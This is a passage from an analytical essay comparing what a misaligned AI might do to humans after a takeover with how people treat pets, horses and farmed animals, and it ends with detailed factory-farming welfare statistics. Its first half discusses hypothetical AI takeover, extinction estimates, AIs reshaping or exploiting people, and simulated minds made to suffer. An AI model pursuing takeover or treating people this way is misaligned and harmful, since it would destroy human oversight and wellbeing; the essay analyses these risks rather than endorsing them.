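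They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", and list ways this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might govern by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even if people come to hate them. It might count nearly all life forms as people, and build a paradise for nematodes because there are so many of them. They offer these as illustrations and expect the actual outcome to be stranger.

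They also expect the AI to alter the people it keeps. They compare it to conservation-minded humans, who might well remove malaria-carrying mosquitoes and agonising parasites if they could, rather than preserve nature exactly as it is. Soares makes a similar point about horses, which people kept because they liked them, even after machines took over the work. An AI that enjoyed having people around might let them live, but he expects it could enjoy an "optimized" facsimile more.

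Christiano thinks this is not how people ordinarily help others. If you try to help some creatures and they hate what you are doing, you try something else. Most people would ask the creatures what they want and wouldn't kill them after learning that they want to live. He says that in practice, respecting what others want usually involves ideas like autonomy and self-determination, and that a helper doesn't need a complete theory of what someone wants most deeply to avoid killing them.

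Soares describes a more gradual process, in which the creatures agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. For example, he says teenagers with foolish philosophies might commit to them for life if somebody gave them the power. I think Christiano has the stronger argument when the proposed help is obviously terrible, because "stop when they scream" is a simple rule that doesn't require much shared philosophy. The rule offers less protection when the change is slow or when the helper shapes what the next generation wants.

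The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more plausible that an AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in a direction it preferred. This would be a case of partial concern.

### Pets and pedigree dogs

Pets are a better test of slight kindness than farm animals. Most owners love their pets, want them to be well, and have little to gain from hurting them. Farm animals are a poor test because people have a strong motive to treat them unkindly.

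People care about their pets enough to spend a good deal of money on them. Americans spent about $38 billion on veterinary care and related products in 2023, according to the American Pet Products Association. That is about 380 times a millionth of humanity's resources, which on Christiano's figures is about $100 million a year. A dog with a mended leg benefits even when its owner paid as much for their own peace of mind as for the dog. Pets also have legal protection in England and Wales, where the Animal Welfare Act 2006 requires owners to take reasonable steps to meet their animals' needs, including protection from pain, injury and disease.

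Pedigree breeders, by contrast, have selected pugs for flat faces, which crams the soft tissue of the airway into a shortened skull. *Health of Pug dogs in the UK* (O'Neill et al., 2022) compared the veterinary records of about 4,300 pugs with those of nearly 22,000 other dogs. The pugs had 1.9 times the odds of at least one disorder in a year, and about 54 times the odds of the breathing disorder that comes with a flat face. Of the 40 common disorders compared, pugs had a higher risk of 23 and a lower risk of seven.

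Breeding has also harmed dogs that aren't flat-faced. Many Cavalier King Charles spaniels develop heart valve disease, and some have skulls too small for their brains, which can lead to painful spinal cord damage. Norway's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that breeding Cavaliers broke the country's animal welfare law.

Flat-faced dogs suffer because of the feature people like in them, although hardly anyone wants them to suffer. An owner may pay a surgeon thousands of dollars to widen an airway that a breeder narrowed on purpose. The owner gives this dog's welfare a high weight, but the breeder chose a flat face before there was a dog to care about. An AI that designed people could be in both positions, caring deeply about everyone alive while being careless about the people it designed next.

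Christiano's rule about stopping when the creatures object doesn't work well here either. Dogs can't complain in words (people can, which matters for the comparison with AI), and owners can miss the signs they do give. Packer, Hendricks and Burn (2012) asked owners at a London veterinary hospital about their dogs' breathing. Among owners whose dogs had the flat-faced breathing disorder, 58 per cent said their dog had no breathing problem, even though many reported frequent snoring or noisy breathing. The percentage is rough because the study included only 31 affected dogs. But these owners cared enough to bring their dogs to a specialist hospital, and many seem to have taken the symptoms as normal for the breed.

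Pets therefore offer evidence for both sides of the argument. Soares and Yudkowsky are right that fondness can lead the stronger side to remake the weaker one in harmful ways, possibly without noticing. But many mongrels and working dogs have no comparable inherited disease, and they get the same veterinary care and legal protection. Since 2018, the law in England has also forbidden licensed breeders to breed from a dog if its genes, body or health make it reasonable to expect harm to the dog or its puppies. Breeders still sell large numbers of flat-faced puppies, so the rule has had little effect so far.

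### Competition among AIs

The argument so far is about a single AI with resources to spare. But there may be many AIs competing with each other, and small kindnesses might not survive the competition. Beren Millidge traces this worry to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop (2025). AIs can copy themselves very quickly, so their numbers could grow until resources are scarce again. Any value that doesn't help an AI compete would then tend to disappear.

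In the 2024 thread, a commenter applies this to slight care. Some AIs will care about people a bit more than others, but the ones that spread will be those best at seizing resources and building successors like themselves, and caring about human welfare doesn't help an AI do either. That care would have to last until the AIs learned to cooperate well enough to stop competing so hard.

Greenblatt answers that selection favours AIs that act to gain long-run power, and an AI can do that whatever it ultimately wants. One that cares slightly about people can compete as hard as the rest and be kind once it is secure. That seems right, but people have to survive until then. If the competition heats the Earth until the oceans boil, someone has to build enormous shelters while the AIs are still competing, and an AI that can spare only a billionth of its resources may not have enough to build them.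 Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that the AIs would reach an agreement before that happened.

Competition also changes how much an AI could lose by being kind. A delay of a few days makes almost no difference to what all the AIs end up with between them, but if an AI is at war with its equals, it could decide who gets most of the total. For this reason Christiano, in his comment on Soares's essay, considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. His slight-kindness argument works best for an AI that has already won, or for AIs at peace.

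### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt expects that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die, and he puts the chance of literal extinction in that case at around 25 per cent. These figures are guesses from a post he describes as "pretty low-effort notes", but they show how much each part of the argument contributes.

He starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He sees about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, or locked in a race, or never get round to it. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't expand quickly, he gets a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. He adds about 4 points for AIs that actively want people dead or drastically changed,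 and 5 for extinction during the takeover. In the 75 per cent of cases without extinction, he expects around 35 per cent of people to die, which adds about 26 points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

The 85 per cent, though, covers more than the AI's own kindness. It includes the possibility that someone else, such as an alien civilisation the AI meets later, gives it something in return for keeping people alive. It also includes acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate cooperate by predicting what the others would do. In the comments, Greenblatt attributes perhaps 60 per cent of his optimism to trade and 40 per cent to the AI's own kindness. He also gives a later estimate of about 35 per cent that AIs would care enough about keeping people alive, for its own sake, to use even a ten-billionth of their resources on it. If that is right, AIs would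 probably lack the kindness Christiano describes. Greenblatt had also become more pessimistic about industrial expansion, and put the chance that it kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35 per cent.

These estimates of death don't translate easily into estimates of suffering. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them drastically without their consent, and he notes that survivors could meet fates as bad as death or worse. An AI might also care just enough to keep people alive in shelters on a ruined planet, which could cause far more suffering than quick extinction.

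But an AI that has gone to that trouble could make people comfortable with very few additional resources. Greenblatt estimates that giving humanity a star a few decades later would take much less than a hundred-billion-billionth of the resources in reach, a trivial amount compared with the initial delay. Since preventing misery would take so little, any that remained would probably come from a feature the AI wanted to keep, as with the pug breeder.

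## The case that usefulness, not regard, is what harms animals

According to the third position, farmed animals suffer because they are the cheapest way to get something people want, and nobody involved needs to have a view about whether chickens should exist. A pug breeder wants something about the dog itself, but most chicken farmers don't feel that way about chickens and would probably sell something else if it paid better. If this position is right, farming combines use with indifference, so its enormous scale is good evidence about what happens to beings who are useful to a stronger agent, but weak evidence about the effects of partial concern.

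Writers on s-risks mostly attribute the suffering of farmed animals to their usefulness rather than to how people regard them. Baumann, who counts factory farms as incidental harm, writes that "it just so happens" that the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products makes the animals miserable. Sotala and Gloor report a more hopeful version from West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy" and put up with cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want. If growing meat from cells became more efficient than raising animals, the same laziness could end factory farming, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves.

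But regard, like use, can harm animals incidentally, as with the pug breeder. The deciding question is whether people want the animal itself or a product that something else could supply. The best evidence is what they do when a good, cheap substitute becomes available.

Better technology can also make the use of animals crueller before it makes the animals unnecessary. Chickens kept indoors used to fall ill from lack of vitamin D, so farmers had to let them out into the sun. Once farmers could add the vitamin to the feed, they could keep the birds indoors for life.

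### Horses after tractors

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. This decline of about 87 per cent accelerated over time, with numbers falling by 44 per cent in the twenty years to 1940, 46 per cent in the next ten, and 57 per cent in the eight after that. Tractors were faster and saved money. A 1943 study in the South found that replacing mules with a tractor cut operating expenses per acre by up to half for certain jobs.

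*Less Horses*, a wartime newspaper item, reports that horse numbers began to fall in 1915 but mule numbers rose until 1925. Farmers kept mules mainly in the South, where labour was cheap and a family with a few acres of cotton or tobacco often couldn't afford a tractor. We would expect this pattern if farmers kept the animals only for their work.

Some of the horses and mules no longer needed for farm work were put to a new use as animal food. In 1940, the number slaughtered for this purpose was 6 per cent of the number that disappeared from farms. By 1956 it was 49 per cent, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Csorba's yearly figures for 1948 to 1958 add up to about 2.7 million animals.

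Even so, tractors probably prevented a great deal of suffering. The decline in horses took longer than most horses live, so farmers could bring much of it about by breeding fewer. As a result, fewer horses were born to pull ploughs with sores on their shoulders. By the measure used here, the loss of most of the country's horses may have been good.

Yet the United States still has 6.65 million horses, according to the American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact of the Horse Industry in the USA* (2023). Csorba's total isn't strictly comparable, because it covers only animals on farms and includes mules. Recreation is by far the largest use. US Equestrian's *American Horse Council Study Finds Equestrian Recreation Industry Has Significant Economic Impact*, which describes another of the Council's studies, gives figures that add up to about 3.9 million horses kept mainly for recreation.

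Tractors ended ploughmen's interest in horses, but people who ride for pleasure or go to races still want them, and often want one particular horse. They want horses even though riders could buy a motorbike and machines have been faster than any horse for over a century. Usefulness in the ploughman's sense therefore doesn't explain why a racehorse that breaks a leg today was on the track.

### Pig and cattle insulin

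For most of the twentieth century, people with diabetes injected insulin extracted from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In the 1980s, companies began selling human insulin produced by genetically modified microbes, and nearly everyone eventually switched to it or to later variants. In July 2025, Wockhardt UK described itself in *Hypurin® Porcine Insulin range* (2025) as the world's only remaining manufacturer of pig insulin. It was discontinuing the vials but would still sell cartridges.

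A few patients didn't want to switch from animal insulin. In Canada, 60 to 100 people still relied on it when Wockhardt withdrew it, according to the Canadian Society of Endocrinology and Metabolism's *Drug Discontinuation Alert* (2025). In its *Notice*, Health Canada authorised imports of British stock that expired in May 2026 and said there would be no more after that.

These patients prefer the animal original because it suits them. They have no particular interest in pigs, and would presumably take the same molecule if it were made without animals. This is still a case of use, in which the substitute doesn't work equally well for everyone.

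Their need did not keep the supply going either. Cattle insulin had already become unavailable in 2017, according to a notice from the diabetes charity IDDT (2017), because Wockhardt could no longer find a supplier for the active ingredient, even though there was no shortage of cattle. If people hope to stay safe from an AI by being useful to it, serving one small purpose may not be enough.

The new insulin can't have done much for pigs, either. The pancreases came from animals that farmers were already raising for meat, and farmers would still kill pigs for meat if they couldn't sell the pancreases. A substitute spares an animal only if it replaces the use that makes the animal worth raising.

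### Meat without the animal

In 1931, Winston Churchill predicted that people would "escape the absurdity of growing a whole chicken" to eat the breast or wing, and grow those parts separately. Flynn (2026), in *Sunday Edition*, quotes him in an article on cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Companies making cultivated meat and seafood attracted over $2.5 billion in investment from 2021 to 2023. Some of it came from Tyson Foods and JBS, two of the world's largest meat producers, which suggests that they care about selling meat, not whether it comes from a cow.

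The substitute is barely on the market, though. Only seven companies have clearance to sell cultivated meat, and only in Singapore, the United States and Australia, according to the *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) from the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat. Investment fell from $144 million in 2024 to $73.9 million in 2025. Several companies say the liquid they feed the cells now costs 20 cents a litre or less, over 99 per cent below its price a few years ago, but making a profit is still hard.

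Plant-based meat is a better test because shoppers have been able to buy it for years. It accounts for just under 1 per cent of American retail meat sales, and the number of packs sold fell by 11 per cent in 2025, according to the Good Food Institute's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) on plant-based food. But most plant-based foods cost two to four times as much as the animal versions, so buying the animal product is still the lazy choice, and the weak sales count less against West's argument than they seem to.

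Beef is harder to explain this way, because plant-based beef costs only 8 per cent more than the real thing. Taste is part of the answer, since a burger that tastes wrong is a poor substitute even if it is cheap. Consumers give price and taste as their main reasons for not choosing plant-based products.

Plant-based milk has done much better, with 13 per cent of American retail milk sales. Sales to restaurants and canteens rose by 14 per cent by weight in 2025, which the institute thinks was partly because big chains had stopped charging extra for it. Astley reports in *Europe's plant-based food retail market grows as prices become more competitive* that across six European countries, the price gap narrowed in most plant-based categories in 2025 and the volume of sales grew. Sales rose in Germany, Italy, France and Spain but fell in the UK and the Netherlands (Mishra, 2026). On the whole,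 people seem to buy more of the substitute when it gets cheaper or better, as they would if they wanted a product.

Politicians have given some consumers less chance to choose alternatives to conventional meat. Florida and several other American states banned cultivated meat before most people could buy any, after it got caught up in what Euromonitor International's *The landscape of cell cultured meat is shifting* calls the "culture wars". Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court has since upheld Florida's ban. In March 2026, European Union policymakers agreed to ban the word "meat" and 31 related terms for plant-based and cultivated products.

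Bans on lab-grown meat could reflect the usefulness of animals, if their purpose is to protect the income of people who raise them. That can't be their only purpose, because *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading* (Scott-Reid, 2025) reports that some ranchers oppose the bans. Some supporters may value raising animals as a way of life, in which case no substitute, however good, will satisfy them. West's argument assumes that people take the easiest option, but these supporters would be making an effort to keep raising animals.

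Most shoppers probably want meat whether or not it comes from an animal, but nobody has been able to run the decisive test, which would be to sell them an alternative that tastes the same, costs less and is legal everywhere.

### People as horses

Soares and Yudkowsky apply the history of horses to AI in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, also from the online supplement to their book. They say the horse population has fallen by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910, and point out that a similar collapse among humans would be the worst thing that has ever happened to us. Yet horses had it relatively easy, since they remained useful for some farm work and for sport. If people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride, even fewer real ones would be left.

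To survive alongside a superintelligent AI, then, people would have to stay useful to it, or it would have to care about them in particular. Soares and Yudkowsky don't think people can stay useful, because an AI with good enough technology could get more out of the same matter and energy by rearranging them into something more efficient than a person. Survival would then depend on the AI caring about people, and Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that it would if people rush to build it.

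Once the AI builds a better worker, people are no longer useful to it and are in its way. It also has less reason than an American farmer to let them die out gradually, because an old horse takes up only a little grass, while billions of people take up a planet that the AI could be using.

If this is right, farming is a poor guide to what an advanced AI would do with people. A farmer keeps hens because nobody can yet make eggs as cheaply without them. An AI that could make everything it wanted without people would have no reason to farm them, so the likely result would be human extinction rather than centuries of misery.

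The workers that replaced people might suffer instead. Tractors feel nothing, but Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence might build worker robots or software agents that feel pain, if that was the most efficient way to control their behaviour. Pain evolved in a wide variety of animals, so it may be the simplest way to control behaviour. They add that such workers might have few good feelings to offset the bad ones. On one psychological theory, fear and disgust prompt specific reactions, while joy encourages play and exploration, which build up abilities and friendships for later. Joy might be of little use in workers designed to obey. The AI would then be using these workers with indifference to their suffering, as people have used animals, and it could do so on a far larger scale than farming.

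### Fates worse than death as a narrow target

Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to expect death rather than misery. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, he defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that most simple goals imply rearranging the universe in a way that merely kills people. A worse outcome requires an AI that specifically aims for or identifies outcomes of very low value, and few possible AIs do.

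He concludes from this that engineers can't keep an AI powerful enough to save the world far from one that would destroy it, because so many small changes would turn the first into the second. They can only try hard to avoid those changes. But fates worse than death are a small set of outcomes, so engineers can keep their designs far from any that would lead to them. In particular, they shouldn't give an early AI a complete description of human values, *V*. Flipping one sign would turn an AI that maximises *V* into one that maximises −*V*, as in Tomasik's SignFlip. Anyone wanting to blackmail the AI could also use the description to learn exactly what to threaten.

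Yudkowsky expects that an engineer who kept *V* and added a decoy to it would fail. The decoy might tell the AI that the worst possible thing is a sheet of paper with a certain code written on it, so that an AI with a flipped sign would fill the universe with harmless sheets of paper. Yudkowsky thinks the AI would realise that this supposed disaster could happen only because its own goals mentioned it, and would leave the decoy out of any successor it built.

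His preferred solution is an AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids any side effects its operators haven't approved. If it learns from human labels, the labellers should mark death and everything worse than death simply as "bad", so that the AI never learns to tell them apart.

Commenters on the page objected to this. An AI that can't tell the two apart wouldn't choose the lesser evil, and wouldn't help a severely ill patient begging to die. It may also be hard to teach an AI what people value without teaching it what they dread. To learn that someone values not being in pain, for example, the AI has to compare that with being in pain.

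Farm animals don't fit well with the claim that the target is narrow. Egg companies keep hens in cramped cages to produce cheap eggs, without looking for what hens dread most, yet many people think these hens would be better off never having lived. This happens because eggs require a live hen, and making her comfortable costs money. MisconfiguredMinds doesn't fit the claim well either, since an AI that misunderstands happiness isn't looking for what people dread.

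Yudkowsky's claim is most convincing for the worst outcomes, such as torture, which an agent is unlikely to bring about by accident. For ordinary misery on a huge scale, the claim depends on the argument about horses, that people are safe from being farmed only if the AI can get what it wants without keeping them alive.

### How people could stay useful

An AI might not be able to do that straight away. In 1956, when the average American farm had a tractor, about a third of farms still used a horse or mule for at least one day's work. An AI that had just taken over might likewise need people to mine ore and repair power stations until it had enough robots. How it treated them would depend on what got the most work out of them. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's worry that, if software copies of human brains did most of the work, anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive than happy ones.

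Suppose an AI keeps a billion workers for ten years, or 520 weeks, and they are in distress half the time:

**1 billion people × 520 weeks × 0.5 = 260 billion person-weeks of distress**

This is about 32 times as much distress as the indifferent agent causes in the earlier toy example by killing 8 billion people in a week, but only a tenth as much as the partially concerned agent causes over 50 years. A transition could therefore be horrible, but it would end when the robots were ready, and an AI that was good at building robots would want to end it quickly.

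Research could keep people useful to an AI for longer, since Baumann suggests that an AI might study human psychology through simulations. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of conscious simulated minds "mind crime". Sotala and Gloor give an example from Bostrom in which an AI creates simulated humans detailed enough to be conscious, puts them in various situations to see how they react, and then destroys them. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilisations, and the simulated animals could go through the same hunger and disease as real ones.

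The horse argument is much weaker here. A tractor can pull a plough without resembling a horse, but a stand-in for a human in a psychology experiment has to react as a human would. The AI might find a way to predict people's behaviour without creating anyone who can feel, and it might stop once it had learned enough. Until then, the more accurate the stand-in, the more likely it is to suffer as a person would. Scientists face the same problem when they choose animals for experiments because the animals resemble us.

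## Factory farming: how much suffering it causes and what concern has changed

People use far more animals for food than for research or sport, so farming is the best place to measure how much suffering results when demand for animals is strong and people give little weight to their welfare. Slaughterhouses killed about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). This was 1.85 per cent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. Most were chickens. Ducks came second with 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

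The total comes from governments' reports to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and some governments don't report on every species. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that the total also leaves out the male chicks that hatcheries kill because males don't lay eggs. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimates that hatcheries kill 3 to 9 billion of these chicks a year.

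Counts of farmed fish are much rougher because governments report fish by weight. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) divided the tonnage of each species by the typical weight of one fish at slaughter, which mostly had to be looked up online. A thousand tonnes is two million fish if each weighs half a kilogram, but four million if each weighs a quarter of a kilogram. The paper estimated that 78 to 171 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019. The website Fishcount has since estimated 86 to 181 billion for 2022, excluding fish that die before slaughter. The number is probably higher now, because the world's fish and shellfish farms produced more than 100 million tonnes for the first time in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Global fisheries, aquaculture output hits record high* (2026).

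Farms also killed 310 to 950 billion crustaceans in 2022, most of them shrimps and prawns, according to Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed decapod crustaceans*. Crustaceans outnumber all the other farmed animals, though there is less evidence that they feel pain. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) estimates that fishing boats catch 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year. Wild fish, unlike farmed fish, would have existed anyway, so fishing is responsible only for how they die.

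Measuring suffering also requires the number of animals alive at one time, because a chicken that dies at six weeks can suffer for only six weeks. In *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, Anthis and Anthis (2019) estimated this at 31 billion land animals and between 39 and 216 billion fish, with 74 per cent of the land animals and nearly all the fish on factory farms. These shares are uncertain because there is no standard definition of a factory farm, the figure for land animals relies on a source whose method is unclear, and there is little data on conditions in fish farms. The United States has better records, and the Sentience Institute estimates that factory farms there hold 75 per cent of cows and over 99.9 per cent of chickens raised for meat.

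### Why confinement pays

Farmers couldn't always keep animals this way. Vitamin D in the feed let them keep chickens out of the sun, but thousands of birds in one shed also pass infections to each other. From about 1950, farmers could add small doses of antibiotics to the feed, which held down disease and made the animals grow faster. (The European Union and the United States have since restricted this.)

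Breeding changed the animals themselves. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014), in *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, raised chickens from old and new breeding lines side by side on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 birds about 4.2. A shed full of the newer birds produces several times as much meat in the same time, so the farmer can still profit if a few more of them die.

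None of this required anyone to want the animals to suffer. Suppose a medicine costs 2 cents a bird and prevents an infection that would kill one bird in fifty. If each bird is worth $3 at slaughter, the medicine saves an average of 6 cents a bird, so the farmer buys it. Suppose drier bedding also costs 2 cents a bird and prevents painful sores on the feet of half the flock, but the sores don't affect the birds' survival or weight. A farmer who only wants profit doesn't buy the bedding, because he treats the birds' health problems only when they reduce output.

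The parents of meat chickens are an extreme case because farmers keep them on the edge of starvation, according to 80,000 Hours. They have the same enormous appetites as their offspring but have to live much longer, and if they ate as much as they wanted, they would get ill and produce fewer chicks. Feeding them less also saves the farmers money.

### A meat chicken's life

A meat chicken hatches in an incubator, weighing about 40 grams, and never meets its mother. Workers move it to a shed with thousands of others. It may reach slaughter weight in five weeks, though chickens can live for several years.

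The most common injuries come from growing so fast. Fluid can build up in the birds' abdomens, press on their organs and make it hard to breathe. Their legs may not support their weight. Knowles and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, assessed 51,000 birds on British farms at around 40 days old. About 28 per cent walked poorly, and 3 per cent could hardly walk. Lame birds spend more time sitting on a floor covered in droppings, which burn their feet and legs.

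By the last week of its life, each bird often has only about a tenth of a square metre of space, even on free-range farms. The shed may be hotter than 30°C. Some birds get necrotic enteritis, which destroys the small intestine over three or four days.

Then people or machines catch the birds and load them into crates. They often take half the flock first and leave the rest without food or water until they come back. At the slaughterhouse, workers hang many of the birds upside down by their legs, which hurts those with leg problems, and drag their heads through electrified water to stun them. A blade cuts their throats, and they go into hot water. If the stunning and the cut both fail, the bird is still alive when it reaches the water.

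Slaughter is even worse for farmed fish. Mood and colleagues note that most suffocate in air or in a slurry of ice and water without being stunned, and that 70 to 72 per cent have no legal protection at slaughter.

### Counting hours of pain

The research group Welfare Footprint has made the most careful attempt to add up such harms. For each harm, its researchers estimate how many animals it affects, how long it lasts, and how much of that time is spent at each of four levels of pain: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. Disabling pain, like a crippling headache, is bad enough to prevent any enjoyment.

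To take invented numbers, suppose half of all hens break a bone, the break hurts for 160 waking hours, and the pain is disabling for 30 per cent of that time. The average hen then spends 0.5 × 160 × 0.3 = 24 hours in disabling pain from broken bones. The researchers make this calculation for each harm and add up the results.

For laying hens, the researchers counted broken breastbones, pecking wounds from other hens, an infection called egg peritonitis, the final catching and transport, and the frustration of having no nest or place to forage. The forum post *Welfare Footprint Project* reports that a hen in an aviary (a barn with several levels where hens can move around) endures an average of 275 fewer hours of disabling pain than a caged hen. The website *Improving hen welfare* also gives the reductions as percentages, so readers can estimate the totals for each system.

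| Level of pain over a hen's laying life | Conventional cage | Aviary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | 6,730 hours | 2,090 hours | 4,645 hours |
| Hurtful | 4,060 hours | 1,750 hours | 2,313 hours |
| Disabling | 430 hours | 155 hours | 275 hours |
| Excruciating | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 36 seconds |

The caged hen's hours of suffering add up to more than 15 months, which is about as long as many hens lay eggs. She must sleep for some of that time, so the method probably counts some hours more than once, for instance when she has a broken bone and also lacks a nest.

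These numbers depend heavily on a few judgements. Broken breastbones are most common in aviaries, where hens fall or crash into perches. Aviary hens are still estimated to spend less time in disabling pain, mainly because caged hens have no proper place to lay an egg, and the researchers judged that being unable to nest can be as bad as a serious injury. Hens can't tell us whether that is right. If nesting frustration were classed as hurtful rather than disabling, much of the aviary's 275-hour advantage would be in hurtful pain instead.

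The totals also leave out pleasure and any harm the researchers didn't study, which is why Welfare Footprint calls its figures a minimum. The method doesn't specify how many hours of annoying pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain. Someone who cared only about the worst moments would see almost no difference between the two systems. But Rethink Priorities' *Cumulative pain framework* points out that the method is useful for reforms that help in some ways and harm in others, and cage-free housing is such a reform.

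The same approach gives a rough idea of the total for chickens raised for meat. *Improving hen welfare* reports that better standards would spare each bird about 32 hours of disabling pain, or 65 per cent. An ordinary meat chicken must therefore endure about 49 hours of it, a twentieth of a six-week life. With 69 billion killed a year, that comes to:

**69 billion chickens × 49 hours ≈ 3,400 billion hours, or about 20 billion chicken-weeks of disabling pain a year**

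The indifferent agent in the earlier toy example caused 8 billion person-weeks of distress by killing everyone on Earth. If a chicken's pain counts a tenth as much as a person's, the chicken industry causes that much distress every four years, and has done so for decades. This estimate of the chickens' distress is too high if many of the birds belong to slower-growing breeds, and it excludes pain classed as "hurtful", laying hens, pigs and fish.

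### Housing laws

Campaigners have focused on the tightest confinement. A caged hen has about 0.07 square metres of space, not enough to flap her wings. A pregnant sow in a gestation crate can't turn around. Sweden and the UK ban gestation crates, and the EU has limited them to the first four weeks of pregnancy since 2013.

The best-known American law is California's Proposition 12, which 63 per cent of voters approved in 2018, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. Its central test, quoted on the campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, is whether an animal can lie down, stand up, fully extend its limbs and turn around freely. The law covers hens, breeding pigs and veal calves. It applies to food sold in California as well as food produced there, so a pig farmer in Iowa who wants to sell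 to Californians has to follow it. Pork producers challenged this in the Supreme Court and lost in 2023.

They then turned to Congress. In 2026, the House of Representatives passed a farm bill with a section that would have stopped states from setting such rules for meat from elsewhere. House and Senate negotiators left that section out of the version they released on 6 December 2026, according to SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026). Both chambers still have to vote on the bill. This is the fifth time since 2008 that an attempt to override the state laws through Congress has failed, according to Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026). The group counts 14 other states with laws similar to California's.

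Europe has moved more slowly than its politicians promised. About 1.4 million people signed a petition to end the use of cages, and in 2021 the European Commission said it would propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline. On 25 November 2026 the General Court of the European Union ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not setting a new timetable, but did not order a ban (*European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’*, 2026).

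By then the Commission had announced plans for new rules on hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and on pigs by July 2027. Ducks and rabbits, which the petition also covered, aren't in the plans, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026).

*EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming* (Harvey, 2026) first reported the plan on 11 November. *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (FarmingUK, 2026) gives details from a leaked draft, which the Commission was due to present formally on 9 December. Farmers with cages would have 12 years to convert, so the last cages could remain until 2040 if the law took effect in 2028. About 135 million EU hens, 34.5 per cent of the flock, were still in cages in 2025. The UK government has proposed to end cages by 2032.

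A hen lays for little more than a year before slaughter, so farmers could keep about ten more hens in a cage, one after another, before the EU's proposed deadline.

### Corporate pledges

Campaigners have also pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and over 2,000 companies have promised to. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups that tracks these pledges, reported in 2024 that companies had kept 89 per cent of those due by the end of 2023. That is a surprisingly good record for voluntary promises, though the figure relies largely on what the companies report, and some of the biggest buyers had later deadlines. Walmart fell well short of its 2025 target, and Kroger replaced its own 2025 target with a weaker one for 2030.

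Pledges and state laws helped raise the cage-free share of hens in the United States from about one in ten in 2015 to more than four in ten by 2025, an increase of about 100 million hens. By Welfare Footprint's figures, those 100 million hens avoid about 27 billion hours of disabling pain over their laying lives, or about 21 billion hours a year.

Growth in slaughter can quickly outweigh a gain like this. Slaughter rose 1.85 per cent in 2024, which meant about 1.6 billion more land animals than the year before. If nine in ten of them were conventional meat chickens, those chickens endured about 70 billion hours of disabling pain, over three times as much as the American hens were spared that year. The growth and the gain have separate causes, and the hens are better off regardless. But concern has mostly reduced the suffering of particular animals and has done little to limit how many are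 farmed.

The Sentience Institute credits public pressure with getting some hens out of cages, but those hens are still on factory farms. The institute sees little change in recent years in the percentage of animals on factory farms.

### What a cage-free egg costs

The threshold rule weighs the gain in welfare against what people must give up for it, and eggs are one of the few cases with numbers for both.

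The leaked EU draft estimates the extra cost of production at about 0.3 euro cents an egg. About 0.1 cents of this is for ending the killing of male chicks, which leaves 0.2 cents for getting rid of cages. If that is an average over all eggs, including those from hens already out of cages, then the cost falls on the 34.5% of eggs that come from caged hens, and is about 0.6 cents for each of them (0.2 ÷ 0.345). A hen lays perhaps 400 eggs, so keeping her cage-free for life would cost about €2.40 more.

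She would gain less than the hen in the table. The EU banned bare wire cages in 2012, and the "enriched" cages that remain have perches and a nesting area. Suppose she avoids only 100 hours of disabling pain and nothing else. Then:

**€2.40 ÷ 100 hours = 2.4 cents for each hour of disabling pain avoided**

The American figures are similar. The Coalition for Sustainable Egg Supply, a group of food companies and universities, found in 2015 that eggs from aviaries cost about 36 per cent more to produce than eggs from conventional cages. For an egg that costs 7 cents, the extra cost is 2.5 cents, or $10 over a hen's life. Divided by 275 hours, that $10 is a little under 4 cents an hour.

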